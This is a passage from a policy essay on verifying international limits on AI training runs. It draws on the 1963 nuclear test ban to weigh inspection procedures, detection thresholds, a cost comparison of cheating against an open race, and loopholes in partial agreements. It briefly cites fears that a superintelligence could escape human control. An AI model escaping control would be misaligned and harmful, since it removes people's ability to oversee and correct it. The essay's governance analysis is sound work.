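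In 1963 the governments also owned the bombs and knew when they tested one. Private companies lead AI development, so a government would need to know what its own companies were doing before it could prove anything to a rival. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Belfield suggests that companies start by notifying the government before large runs, then report how they use their data centres, and eventually admit auditors. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also think that governments can constrain AI development in ways that independent auditors can check. Rules like these would create records that an international inspector could later use.

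Governments also have less recent practice negotiating inspections. They made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, according to another post from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### Settling procedures before numbers

Foster argued for settling the rules of inspection before the number of inspections, which Tsarapkin resisted in January 1963. Foster's argument also applies to AI. Ten inspections a year would be of little use if the host could take a month to admit inspectors, because a site with 1,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

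Negotiators would have to decide who chooses the building to inspect, how quickly inspectors arrive, what they may copy and what happens if the host refuses. They would also need definitions. Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)." The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, has to specify how to count operations that chips carry out at different levels of precision, and when several small groups of connected chips count as one large one. A developer could exploit a loose rule on either point without hiding anything.

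Tsarapkin's objection that technical discussions can hold up an agreement for years also applies to AI. Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the 1996 treaty's monitoring system. AI negotiators have less time than Tsarapkin did. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI training methods become three times as efficient each year, which would make them more than a thousand times as efficient in seven years. Rules written for one generation of chips could be out of date before countries ratified them.

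Daley proposes short rounds of joint testing, which could start unofficially before governments take firm positions. Laboratories, chip makers and government agencies would test monitoring systems and record what they detect and what they leak. This would help with the procedures, but either side could still use them to delay. Conditional offers would have worked better in 1963 than insisting on settling either the number of inspections or the rules first, and they could work here. One government could offer to accept fewer inspections if the other agreed to admit inspectors within 48 hours and let them check every serial number. The number and the rules would be part of the same bargain, and a refusal would show which was the real obstacle.

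### Deciding how much uncertainty to accept

In 1958 the U.S. government never told James Fisk how large an explosion it could accept missing, so the scientists had to choose a threshold themselves. Governments that want an AI agreement could first decide how large an undeclared training run their monitoring must detect, with what probability, and how soon. Engineers could then work out how many inspections and sensors that would take.

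A prior answer would also make it harder to keep raising the standard. Daley warns that opponents can present every imaginable method of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Decoupling was a real technique, but its practical value depended on assumptions about rock and construction, and critics could choose the assumptions that made it look easiest. Daley suggests that independent teams test methods of evasion under conditions both sides have agreed on beforehand. The teams would publish their conclusions and ranges of uncertainty, but not instructions for cheating.

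A government has good reasons to resist stating publicly what chance of detection is enough. A president who announced a standard of 70 percent would be telling opponents that he accepted a 30 percent chance of failure, and telling a violator what odds to expect. He also could not bind his successors. The right standard may change, since missing a run of 10²⁵ FLOP becomes more dangerous as training methods improve. A private standard, reviewed on fixed dates, would avoid some of these problems. It would help the negotiators, as Fisk's answer would have, but it would do less to restrain critics who had never agreed to it.

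Scher and colleagues write that the creation of superintelligence outside their agreement "cannot be allowed to happen even once." No inspection system can guarantee that. They do accept uncertainty about smaller violations, and they set the limit on training runs below the level they expect to be dangerous, so a violator who slightly exceeded it would not necessarily create anything disastrous. A lower limit makes missed violations less dangerous, but it also requires inspectors to find smaller sites.

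### Comparing an imperfect agreement with no agreement

McNamara weighed the risk of Soviet cheating against the risk of having no treaty. For AI, the equivalent comparison is between the risk of a hidden training run under an agreement and the risk of the unrestricted runs that governments and companies would carry out without one.

The strongest objection is that one undetected AI violation might matter far more than one small nuclear test. A little arithmetic helps to show when this is decisive. Let D be the loss to a government if its rival gains a decisive lead by cheating, R the loss it expects from an open race, and c the chance that the rival cheats and succeeds. Leaving out other costs and benefits, the agreement is better if cD is smaller than R, or

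c < R / D.

If losing to a secret project would be ten times as bad as an open race, a government should accept the agreement only if the chance of successful cheating is below 10 percent. Cheating on a test ban would have done only modest harm, because small explosions would have given Moscow limited help, so the United States could have tolerated a much higher chance of missing one. The figures for AI are unknown, but this calculation shows why governments might reasonably demand far more verification than Kennedy did.

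The objection is strongest when a government fears losing to its rival. If it fears instead that people will lose control of the AI, a hidden run is dangerous to everyone, including the country that carries it out. But without an agreement, that country and others would probably carry out similar runs openly. An agreement that prevented most of these runs could reduce the danger even if it missed one. It would not do so if it made governments careless about other protections, or if people working in secret took fewer precautions.

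How much a country can gain by cheating also depends on the kind of agreement. If both countries have stopped developing AI, a cheat may gain a lead that the other cannot quickly close. Under Daley's declaration agreement, both keep developing AI, so one hidden training run gives a smaller advantage. That makes imperfect verification easier to accept, but the agreement also does less to slow the race.

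Panda and McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, but admit that this becomes harder as the possible consequences grow. American planners never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike, and governments now worry that a superintelligence will escape control or that an adversary will cross an important threshold first.

It helps to separate fears about how someone might cheat from fears about what the cheating might cause. Researchers can test methods of cheating, as American engineers did in the 1960s when they tried to dig a cavity for decoupling. A team could try to hide 1,000 chips from a trial monitoring system. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would destroy humanity, so governments will have to decide how seriously to take that possibility without such evidence. Panda and McKeon's advice is sound for methods of cheating, but it does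 not show that governments exaggerate the consequences.

### What a partial agreement would leave out

After the limited treaty of 1963, nuclear testing moved underground. An AI agreement that limited only the size of training runs would probably have a similar effect. Developers could improve a model after its initial training, or let it compute for longer when answering questions. Daley notes that such "reasoning" models can gain new abilities without a new training run. Companies could also look for more efficient methods, spread work over many small sites, or move it to countries outside the agreement.

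Scher and colleagues try to close these gaps in advance. Their draft sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models, forbids research that would make training much more efficient, and restricts chip sales to countries that do not join. Each addition makes verification harder. They propose to check the research ban by interviewing scientists and placing auditors in some organisations, but admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. They also wrote that models in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. If later models can, the agreement would have to control inference too, which they expect to require more invasive measures.

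Leaving something out may make an agreement possible. The exemption for underground tests made the limited treaty acceptable to both the Joint Chiefs and Khrushchev, and the treaty still ended the fallout from the signatories' tests. An AI agreement that covered only the largest data centres could likewise give useful warning and win over companies that would fight a broader one.

Underground tests did not make atmospheric tests harder to detect. Work on more efficient training, however, would weaken the limit on computation, because every improvement lets a smaller, better-hidden site do what once took a large one. A partial AI agreement could therefore lose its value over time even if everyone obeyed it, unless it let the parties lower the limit.

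Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 treaty as a precedent for starting with what governments can verify and adding the rest later. Its history is less encouraging than they suggest. The treaty left out underground tests partly because they were hard to detect and partly because powerful people in Washington wanted to conduct them. A treaty banning those tests took another 33 years to negotiate and is still not in force. To avoid a similar delay, an AI agreement could set a date on which its first limits expire unless the parties extend them to the activities left out. That would put pressure on companies and governments that depend on the exemption, though some of them might prefer to let the agreement lapse.
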